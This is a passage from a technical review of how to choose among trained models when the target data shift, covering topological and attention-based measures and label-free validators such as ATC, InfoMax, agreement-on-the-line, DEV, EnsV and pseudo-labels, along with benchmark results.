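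The main test used 21 versions of one network, saved every ten epochs (passes through the data) while it trained on CIFAR-10. A lower score is meant to indicate a better version, and on newly collected photos the rank correlation between score and accuracy was −0.945. The selected version was the most accurate of the 21 on these photos, at 89.75 percent. On the most severely damaged pictures, the selected version was 70.5 percent accurate and the best was 71.0 percent.

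The main comparison includes only the score's components and fixed combinations of them. The log-determinant alone had a correlation of −0.913 and also selected the best version on the new photos. The paper does not compare the score with source validation or with taking the last saved version. Either might have done as well, since source accuracy ranked models almost perfectly on shifts like this one in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

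Accuracy usually rises during training, so any quantity that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it. Hazratian and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a smaller test, in which networks classified research papers from later years. Two topological measures had correlations of 0.96 and 0.94 with target accuracy. Controlling for training epoch and validation accuracy changed these to −0.29 and 0.37. The measures may still carry some information about target accuracy, but most of the original correlation reflected training progress.

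One of their experiments with the score's design is also hard to interpret. Without the requirement that the score stay stable under harmless changes, it appeared to select a version 22 points less accurate than the best. But the accuracies given for the selected version and the best one, 70.546 and 92.536 percent, are those that the full score's choice achieved on the most severe and the mildest damage, respectively. The apparent loss therefore seems to come from treating each level of damage as a separate candidate.

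The measures' correlations with gap and with accuracy also differed in a test on five language models trained on MNLI and tested on HANS, a set of sentences on which word-matching shortcuts fail. Many of the measures had correlations of about −0.9 with the drop in accuracy from MNLI to HANS, but their correlations with accuracy on HANS were weaker and sometimes inconsistent.

### Attention patterns that reveal a rule

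Measures designed for a particular task can be more informative. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Transformers are networks that use *attention*, weights that control how much each position draws on the others. In the training data, checking that a string had as many opening as closing brackets gave the same answers as checking that the brackets nested properly. The target strings, such as "))((", had equal numbers of each but did not nest properly.

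All 270 networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but on the target strings some followed the counting rule and others mostly followed the nesting rule. Using only familiar strings, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads (the units that compute attention weights) that separated positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they had not. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the target strings. These made up 68 percent of all the networks that did so.

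The researchers also measured how often each method ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, where 0.5 is chance. They compared the head rule with five general attention statistics and with the training settings alone.

| Information used | Random split of networks | Training settings held out |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
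| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A network's settings predict its behaviour on target strings better than its attention patterns do when one already knows how other networks with the same settings behave on those strings. For unfamiliar settings, the attention patterns still help, but the settings are almost useless. Looking for a nesting head also requires knowing which rules are possible and which one is right, and both were known in this experiment.

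The presence of an attention head can predict that a network follows the nesting rule even if the head does not help it do so. When Li and colleagues made all attention uniform, networks with one type of nesting head followed the rule less often, but networks with another type followed it more often. The correlation may still be enough for choosing a network, provided it also holds in the new pool.

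### Tree-like computation

Sentences have a similar nested structure, a tree in which words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) measures how closely a transformer's computation follows such a tree. For each phrase, the method compares its representation in the full sentence with its representation when the network can't use the surrounding words. It then searches for the tree whose phrase representations change least in total. The score is the average total change for random trees minus the total for the best tree found.

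On two of three tasks, this score correlated better with accuracy on new combinations of words than source accuracy did. On the third, source accuracy predicted the results perfectly. Murty and colleagues suggest choosing the most tree-like version of the network among those with similar source accuracy. Their correlations come from versions saved during training, and the score rose during training in seven of eight networks, so training time may explain part of this result too.

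Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* why a measure other than source accuracy could help decide when to stop training. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a word-order rule and a sentence-structure rule. Accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off early. When source validation would have stopped training, average accuracy on new structures was below 40 percent, but much longer training raised it to about 80 percent or more.

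Networks of intermediate depth generalised best and were also the most tree-like. Weight norms and attention sparsity did not identify this depth. But the comparison covered only three depths on each of two tasks, so a random choice of depth would be right on both tasks one time in nine.

### Checks for a new measure

Nagarsekar and colleagues recommend reporting rank transfer, comparing a new measure with validation and simple baselines, and checking the selected networks for collapse. A useful test would include these steps:

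1. Fix the measure, and whether high or low values are better, before looking at target labels.
2. Apply it and source validation to the same pools, and compare their regret. A correlation with target accuracy, or with the gap, is not enough.
3. Include baselines that take no insight, such as a random choice, the smallest network, the last saved version and, for numerical predictions, the training average.
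4. Exclude networks that have largely collapsed. Counting units that give zero on all the training examples requires no target data. A limit of one half worked on Amylase, but other architectures may need a different check.
5. If the candidates are versions from one training run, test whether the measure adds anything to training time and source accuracy.

A measure that only matches validation could still be useful when labelled data are scarce, because the validation set could then be used for training. Nagarsekar and colleagues tried this on four tasks, ranking the networks by training loss and activation score together. This gave a lower median target error than training loss alone on all four tasks, and a lower one than random choice on all but Amylase. They did not test whether these differences were statistically significant.

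## Evidence from unlabelled target inputs

Unlabelled inputs from the target regime can help with model selection. For example, a selection rule can use each model's confidence on a hospital's undiagnosed scans, or how often the models agree on them, but it still has to assume how that signal relates to accuracy.

Most of the evidence comes from domain adaptation, where the candidate models themselves usually train on unlabelled target inputs as well as labelled source data. A typical hyperparameter to choose is how strongly training pushes the network to represent source and target inputs similarly. Researchers in this field call a selection rule a *validator*.

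### Estimating one model and ranking many

A method can estimate accuracy well and still rank models badly. If models A and B have target accuracies of 71 and 70 percent, a method that estimates 70 and 71 is off by only one point for each model but picks the wrong one.

Many studies apply one model to many target datasets and check whether the estimates rise and fall with the model's accuracy. Someone choosing a model has one target dataset and many models, so success in such a study is only indirect evidence for a selection rule.

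### Thresholded confidence

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, starts with a score s(x) for how sure a model is of its prediction on input x, such as its highest class probability. It uses labelled source data to find a threshold t for which

share of source examples with s(x) < t = source error

and then applies the same threshold to the target inputs:

estimated target error = share of target inputs with s(x) < t

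If a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 validation scans, the threshold t lies just above the 100 lowest validation scores. If 230 of 1,000 target scans score below t, the estimated target error is 23 percent.

Garg and colleagues tested ATC by keeping the model fixed and varying the target data. After calibration on source data, the version that scores confidence by entropy estimated accuracy with an average error of 0.8 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet photos and 2.7 points on satellite images. When the target images showed class subtypes absent from training, the average error was between 7 and 18 points, depending on the dataset.

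ATC provably works in a simple problem with one reliable and one misleading feature. Its accuracy estimate follows the true accuracy as the misleading feature becomes less trustworthy. But if the reliable feature also takes a narrower range of values in the target regime, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

Confidence is a poor signal when a model relies on a feature that is unreliable in the target regime. On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is as confident in the domain where colour misleads as it is in training. Its accuracy estimated from confidence would stay near 85 percent while its true accuracy is 10 percent, so the estimate would rank it above the shape classifier, which is right 75 percent of the time.

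### Entropy and InfoMax

Other validators skip the source data and score the target predictions directly. The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities p₁, …, p_K is

H(p) = −Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy rule picks the model whose predictions have the lowest average entropy on the target inputs. CODA also uses entropy to measure uncertainty, but here it is applied to a single prediction.

A model that assigns every scan to the same class with certainty has an entropy of zero, so the rule prefers it to any model with doubts. InfoMax, as Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) define it in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, adds a reward for variety:

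InfoMax = H(average prediction) − average H(prediction)

The collapsed model now scores 0. A model that is 90 percent sure of "ill" for half of the scans and 90 percent sure of "healthy" for the rest scores 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.37. The rule picks the model with the highest score.

This repair assumes that the target classes are fairly balanced. If only 10 percent of the patients are ill, a perfect and fully confident classifier scores 0.33, while one that confidently calls half the patients ill scores 0.69.

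### Agreement between pairs of models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to check whether source accuracy is likely to rank networks well. Two models' agreement is the share of inputs on which they predict the same class, so measuring it in both regimes requires no target labels. The paper plots target agreement against source agreement for many pairs of networks, on the same probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy.

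| Target data | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet photos | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10 photos with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Wildlife photos | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
| Tumour images | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

Agreement between models followed a straight line when accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and intercept, but not otherwise. A scattered agreement plot is therefore a reason to doubt source validation, and it can be made without target labels.

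The agreement line can also estimate accuracy. For the new ImageNet photos, its slope is 0.972 and its intercept is −0.274. A network with 80 percent source accuracy has a probit of 0.842, so its estimated target probit is 0.972 × 0.842 − 0.274 = 0.544, or 70.7 percent accuracy. The accuracy line gives 68.7 percent. But a rising line keeps the models in their source order, so these estimates select the same model as source validation.

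The match between the two lines was observed for neural networks and did not hold for other types of model, such as random forests. It is not guaranteed to hold for a new dataset, because changing the true target labels would change the models' accuracies without changing their agreement.

### Weighted validation on learned features

Kaichao You and colleagues (2026) describe deep embedded validation (DEV), a form of importance weighting, in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, first presented in 2019. DEV computes the weights from the features inside each candidate network instead of from the raw inputs, which can produce extreme weights.

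DEV then reduces the noise with a *control variate*, a correction based on a quantity whose true average is known. If the training regime covers the target regime, the weights w average 1 in theory, so a departure from 1 in the sample is due to chance. With ℓ for the loss on an example, the estimated target risk is

R = mean(wℓ) + η (mean(w) − 1), where η = −Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

If the weighted loss averages 0.30, the weights average 1.25 and η is −0.2, the corrected risk is 0.25. SIMSHIFT's *Model Selection* documentation writes the covariance with ℓ instead of wℓ, which does not in general give the lowest variance.

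Working with features brings a new problem, because adaptation methods often train a network to make the features of the two regimes look alike. If training succeeds completely, all the weights equal 1 and DEV becomes source validation. This happens even if the network has matched the wrong classes, giving healthy target scans the features of diseased source scans.

### Agreement with the ensemble

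*Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposes ensemble-based validation (EnsV). For each target input, EnsV averages the class probabilities over all candidates and treats the most probable class as a provisional label. It then picks the candidate that agrees with these labels most often.

In this made-up example, three models give the probability that each of five patients is ill:

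| Scan | Truth | A | B | C | Average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.77 | ill |
| 2 | ill | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | ill |
| 3 | healthy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 | healthy |
| 4 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.23 | healthy |
| 5 | ill | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.53 | ill |

A agrees with the ensemble on five scans, B on four and C on three. EnsV picks A, which is right about every patient. The rule works here because B and C make different mistakes, so the other models outvote each mistake.

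A second pool has the same five patients, but two of its three models share each mistake:

| Scan | Truth | D | E | F | Average | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.80 | ill |
| 2 | ill | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.40 | healthy |
| 3 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.57 | ill |
| 4 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 | healthy |
| 5 | ill | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.77 | ill |

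F agrees with the ensemble on all five scans, and D and E agree with it on four each, so EnsV picks F. But F is the worst model in the pool. It is right about three patients, while D and E are each right about four.

Hu and colleagues say that EnsV is certified to avoid the worst candidate, but their proof covers only the ensemble itself. For any input, the ensemble's loss (the negative logarithm of the average probability that the models give the true class) is no larger than the average of the models' losses, which is no larger than the worst model's loss. In the second pool, the ensemble's average loss is 0.52 and F's is 0.92, as the theorem requires. The theorem doesn't limit the loss of the candidate most similar to the ensemble. A diagnosis for scan 2 alone would have revealed F's mistake.

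### How often validators chose the worst model

Hu and colleagues compared EnsV with eight other validators on image classification, using 12 adaptation methods. In a typical task, the candidates were models trained by one method with different values of one setting. The table shows how often each validator picked the worst candidate. The second column of results covers tasks where some source classes do not occur in the target data, and the third covers tasks where the source model is available but its training data is not.

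| Validator | Same classes | Some classes missing | No source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source validation | 16 of 110 | 2 of 24 | – |
| Importance weighting | 15 of 110 | 3 of 24 | – |
| DEV | 9 of 110 | 1 of 24 | – |
| Reverse validation | 2 of 110 | 1 of 24 | – |
| Entropy | 15 of 131 | 7 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| InfoMax | 9 of 131 | 12 of 24 | 16 of 17 |
| SND | 33 of 131 | 3 of 24 | 11 of 17 |
| Corr-C | 80 of 131 | 4 of 24 | 3 of 17 |
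| EnsV | 0 of 131 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 17 |

Reverse validation trains a new model on the candidate's predictions for the target inputs and tests it on labelled source data. SND (soft neighbourhood density) measures whether similar target inputs form dense groups. Corr-C scores the certainty and variety of the predicted classes, but its 61 percent is worse than random choice from any pool of two or more candidates.

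InfoMax chose the worst model in half of the tasks with missing classes, as expected of a rule that rewards an even spread of predictions across classes. It also failed in 16 of 17 tasks without source data, possibly for a different reason. Some adaptation methods for that setting train the network to make confident and varied predictions, so a network trained too far in this direction can get the best InfoMax score.

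EnsV's record is good evidence that it works on pools like these. If the 131 tasks were independent, zero failures would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3 percent. Choosing the second-worst candidate also counts as a success, so regret is more informative. On Office-Home, averaged over six adaptation methods, the best candidates were 70.7 percent accurate and the worst 60.3 percent. EnsV's choices averaged 70.4 percent, compared with 69.7 for reverse validation, 68.8 for InfoMax, 68.4 for DEV and 66.3 for source validation.

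### The 2023 benchmark of validators

Ericsson and colleagues tested 15 validators, but not EnsV, on larger and more varied pools. For each of six adaptation methods and 21 shifts, they trained networks with ten random configurations and saved 20 versions of each. They kept separate target images for adaptation, validation and testing, because a validator can look better than it is on images the network has already adapted to.

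Rank correlations between validator scores and test accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. V-measure, which groups the inputs by the network's outputs and measures how well the groups match the predicted classes, had the highest correlation.

| Validator | Rank correlation | Accuracy of chosen models |
|---|---|---|
| V-measure | 0.65 | 66.3% |
| Source validation | 0.50 | 65.6% |
| InfoMax | 0.36 | 64.5% |
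| Entropy | 0.30 | 62.1% |
| SND | −0.15 | 34.5% |
| Oracle selection | – | 69.9% |

V-measure beat source validation by less than a point and was 3.6 points below the oracle. Even this small lead may be overstated, because several validators had multiple versions and the table uses the best-performing version of each.

Depending on the method, only 15 to 48 percent of the saved versions beat the unadapted network. This matters for rules like EnsV, whose provisional answers depend on the quality of most of the candidate pool.

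Selecting by entropy sometimes chose badly even when the unadapted network was a candidate. When the networks adapted to one batch of Office-Home images at a time, selecting by entropy gave an average accuracy of 5 percent, even though every pool included the unadapted network, which was 57 percent accurate. With the same kind of adaptation on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, selecting by entropy gave 83 percent accuracy for one method, within two points of the oracle.

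### Synthetic and natural shifts in ODP-Bench

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well methods rank models under a fixed shift. They applied ten methods for predicting performance without target labels to 1,444 trained models and 29 target datasets. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies. They compared models with different architectures together because real pools of models often mix them. Earlier studies often compared only models of the same architecture and reported correlations above 0.95.

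Four methods did best overall. Besides ATC and a method based on the agreement line, these were *neighbourhood invariance*, which checks whether predictions stay the same on altered copies of an input, and COTT. COTT compares the mix of classes that a model predicts in the target regime with the mix of true labels in the source data. Averaging the published correlations by type of shift gives:

| Type of shift | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Neighbourhood invariance |
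|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic damage (4 datasets) | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Natural shifts (22 datasets) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Hardest subgroup (3 datasets) | 0.22 | 0.04 | −0.85 | −0.32 |

Neighbourhood invariance has no result for two text datasets, so its average on natural shifts leaves them out. None of the other six methods averaged above 0.46 on these shifts.

The results behind these averages vary widely. On the tumour images, COTT had a correlation of 0.67 and ATC 0.30, while agreement had −0.64. On Terra Incognita, no method exceeded 0.44. The averages for ATC, agreement and COTT on natural shifts are too close to give much reason to prefer one of them for a new hospital.

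The last row of the table comes from datasets in which the target is the subgroup that models classify least accurately. In CelebA, for example, the target is blond men, whom models often confidently label as not blond because most blond people in the training data are women. Yu and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence causes the failures. COTT may have a further problem because every target label is the same. A perfect model would predict "blond" for everyone, and COTT would give it a bad score because those predictions are far from the mix of labels in the source data.

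The same method can estimate performance better on one dataset but rank models better on another. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC's estimates were off by 1.6 points on Amazon product reviews and by 4.5 points on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches. In ODP-Bench, which used different models, ATC's rank correlations were 0.75 on the reviews and 0.98 on the cell images.

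The main comparison in ODP-Bench does not include source validation, so it does not show how much the unlabelled inputs add, particularly on shifts where source accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly.

### Pseudo-labels

*Pseudo-labels* are model predictions that stand in for true labels. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses them to build a substitute validation set from target inputs. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, give the steps for one family of models:

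1. Split the labelled source data in half and train the candidates on the first half.
2. Train a separate *imputation model* on the second half.
3. Use its predicted probabilities on the target inputs as pseudo-labels.
4. Choose the candidate with the lowest loss against these pseudo-labels.

The imputation model can be inaccurate on individual inputs, but its errors should not be consistently too high or too low. If the pseudo-label for an input is off by u, the measured difference in squared error between candidates f₁ and f₂ on that input is the true difference minus 2u(f₁ − f₂). Over many inputs, this extra term averages out if the errors are random, but not if they are consistently biased.

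For example, if f₁ is 0.1 too high everywhere and f₂ is 0.2 too low, their true squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04. If every pseudo-label is 0.1 too low, the measured errors are 0.04 and 0.01, and the rule picks the wrong candidate. If the pseudo-labels instead have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, those errors shift the 0.03 difference between the two candidates' mean squared errors by only about 0.003 over 10,000 inputs.

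Weill and Wang recommend an imputation model with a weaker smoothing penalty than is usual for prediction, because smoothing introduces bias. In a simulation, increasing the penalty to 100 times its best value raised the chosen model's excess error from 0.011 to 0.114.

Their guarantee assumes that p(y | x) stays the same, that the true function belongs to the family of models, and that the target inputs lie within the region the source data cover. Like importance weighting, it therefore does not apply to an engine speed beyond the measured range, where the imputation model would itself have to extrapolate.

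A dataset of 900 raisins of two varieties meets the first assumption by design. On this dataset, pseudo-labels gave an average target log-loss of 0.428, compared with 0.502 for source validation, 0.469 and 0.478 for two forms of importance weighting, and 0.373 for oracle selection.

Weill and Wang also used pseudo-labels to decide when to stop training a network on the tumour images, though they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this use. Over three runs, the target log-loss averaged 2.09 with source validation, 0.82 with pseudo-labels and 0.43 with the oracle. Source validation stopped training later in every run. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so part of this gain may come from less overconfidence rather than more correct diagnoses.

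### Regression and physical simulations

Regression models usually give no class probabilities, so ATC, entropy and InfoMax do not apply directly. Pseudo-labels still work in principle, and *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift* (2023) develops the method for squared error. One can also adapt the ensemble rule by choosing the candidate closest to the average prediction.

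The cosine example shows the risk of choosing the model closest to the average prediction. At x = 3, the cosine gives −0.99, its series −0.13 and the best-fitting quartic −0.28. The average is −0.47, and the quartic is closest to it. The two polynomials are both too high, so they pull the average away from the true function, the cosine.

Ericsson and colleagues ran a small regression test in which networks located a handwritten digit in a picture. Training pictures had black backgrounds and target pictures had photographic ones. To use validators designed for classification, they divided the coordinates into eight bins. No validator's rank correlation with target performance exceeded 0.17, and source validation had a correlation of −0.29. The best validator on average, which compares the spread of source and target features, chose models with a mean squared error of 35.6, compared with 28.5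 for the oracle.

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test on *neural surrogates*, networks that imitate slow physical simulations. The four tasks are hot rolling of metal, sheet metal forming, and the design of electric motors and heatsinks. Unlabelled target inputs are easy to get because an engineer can list new shapes or materials without running the slow simulations needed to label them. The source and target data cover separate ranges of each task's most important parameter, so this tests numeric extrapolation.

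Setinek and colleagues combined several network types with four adaptation methods at different strengths, over 1,508 training runs. They compared source validation, importance weighting, DEV and oracle selection. The table shows the normalised target error of the best combination for each task at medium difficulty.

| Task | Best choice without target labels | Rule used | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
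| Hot rolling | 0.199 | Source validation | 0.195 |
| Metal forming | 0.055 | DEV | 0.053 |
| Electric motor | 0.043 | Source validation | 0.043 |
| Heatsink | 0.365 | Source validation | 0.348 |

The gaps are at most 5 percent, but they understate the difficulty because Setinek and colleagues used the target error to pick the combination of network, adaptation method and selection rule for each row. An engineer without target results could not do that. Setinek and colleagues conclude that no rule was consistently best. Across all 13 pairings of task and network, the best combination used source validation six times, importance weighting four times and DEV three times.

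The theory behind the two weighting rules does not cover this benchmark, because the parameter ranges do not overlap and the correct weights are all zero. The rules can still produce usable numbers, because estimated weights are rarely exactly zero, but there is no guarantee that those numbers estimate the target error.

Choosing between types of network was the riskier step. On the heatsinks, the best version of Transolver, a transformer for physical simulations, had the lowest source error (0.181) and a target error of 0.400. PointNet, a simpler network, had the highest source error of the four types (0.315) but the lowest target error (0.365). On hot rolling, Transolver again had a lower source error than PointNet (0.023 against 0.029), but its target error was almost three times as high (0.679 against 0.237).
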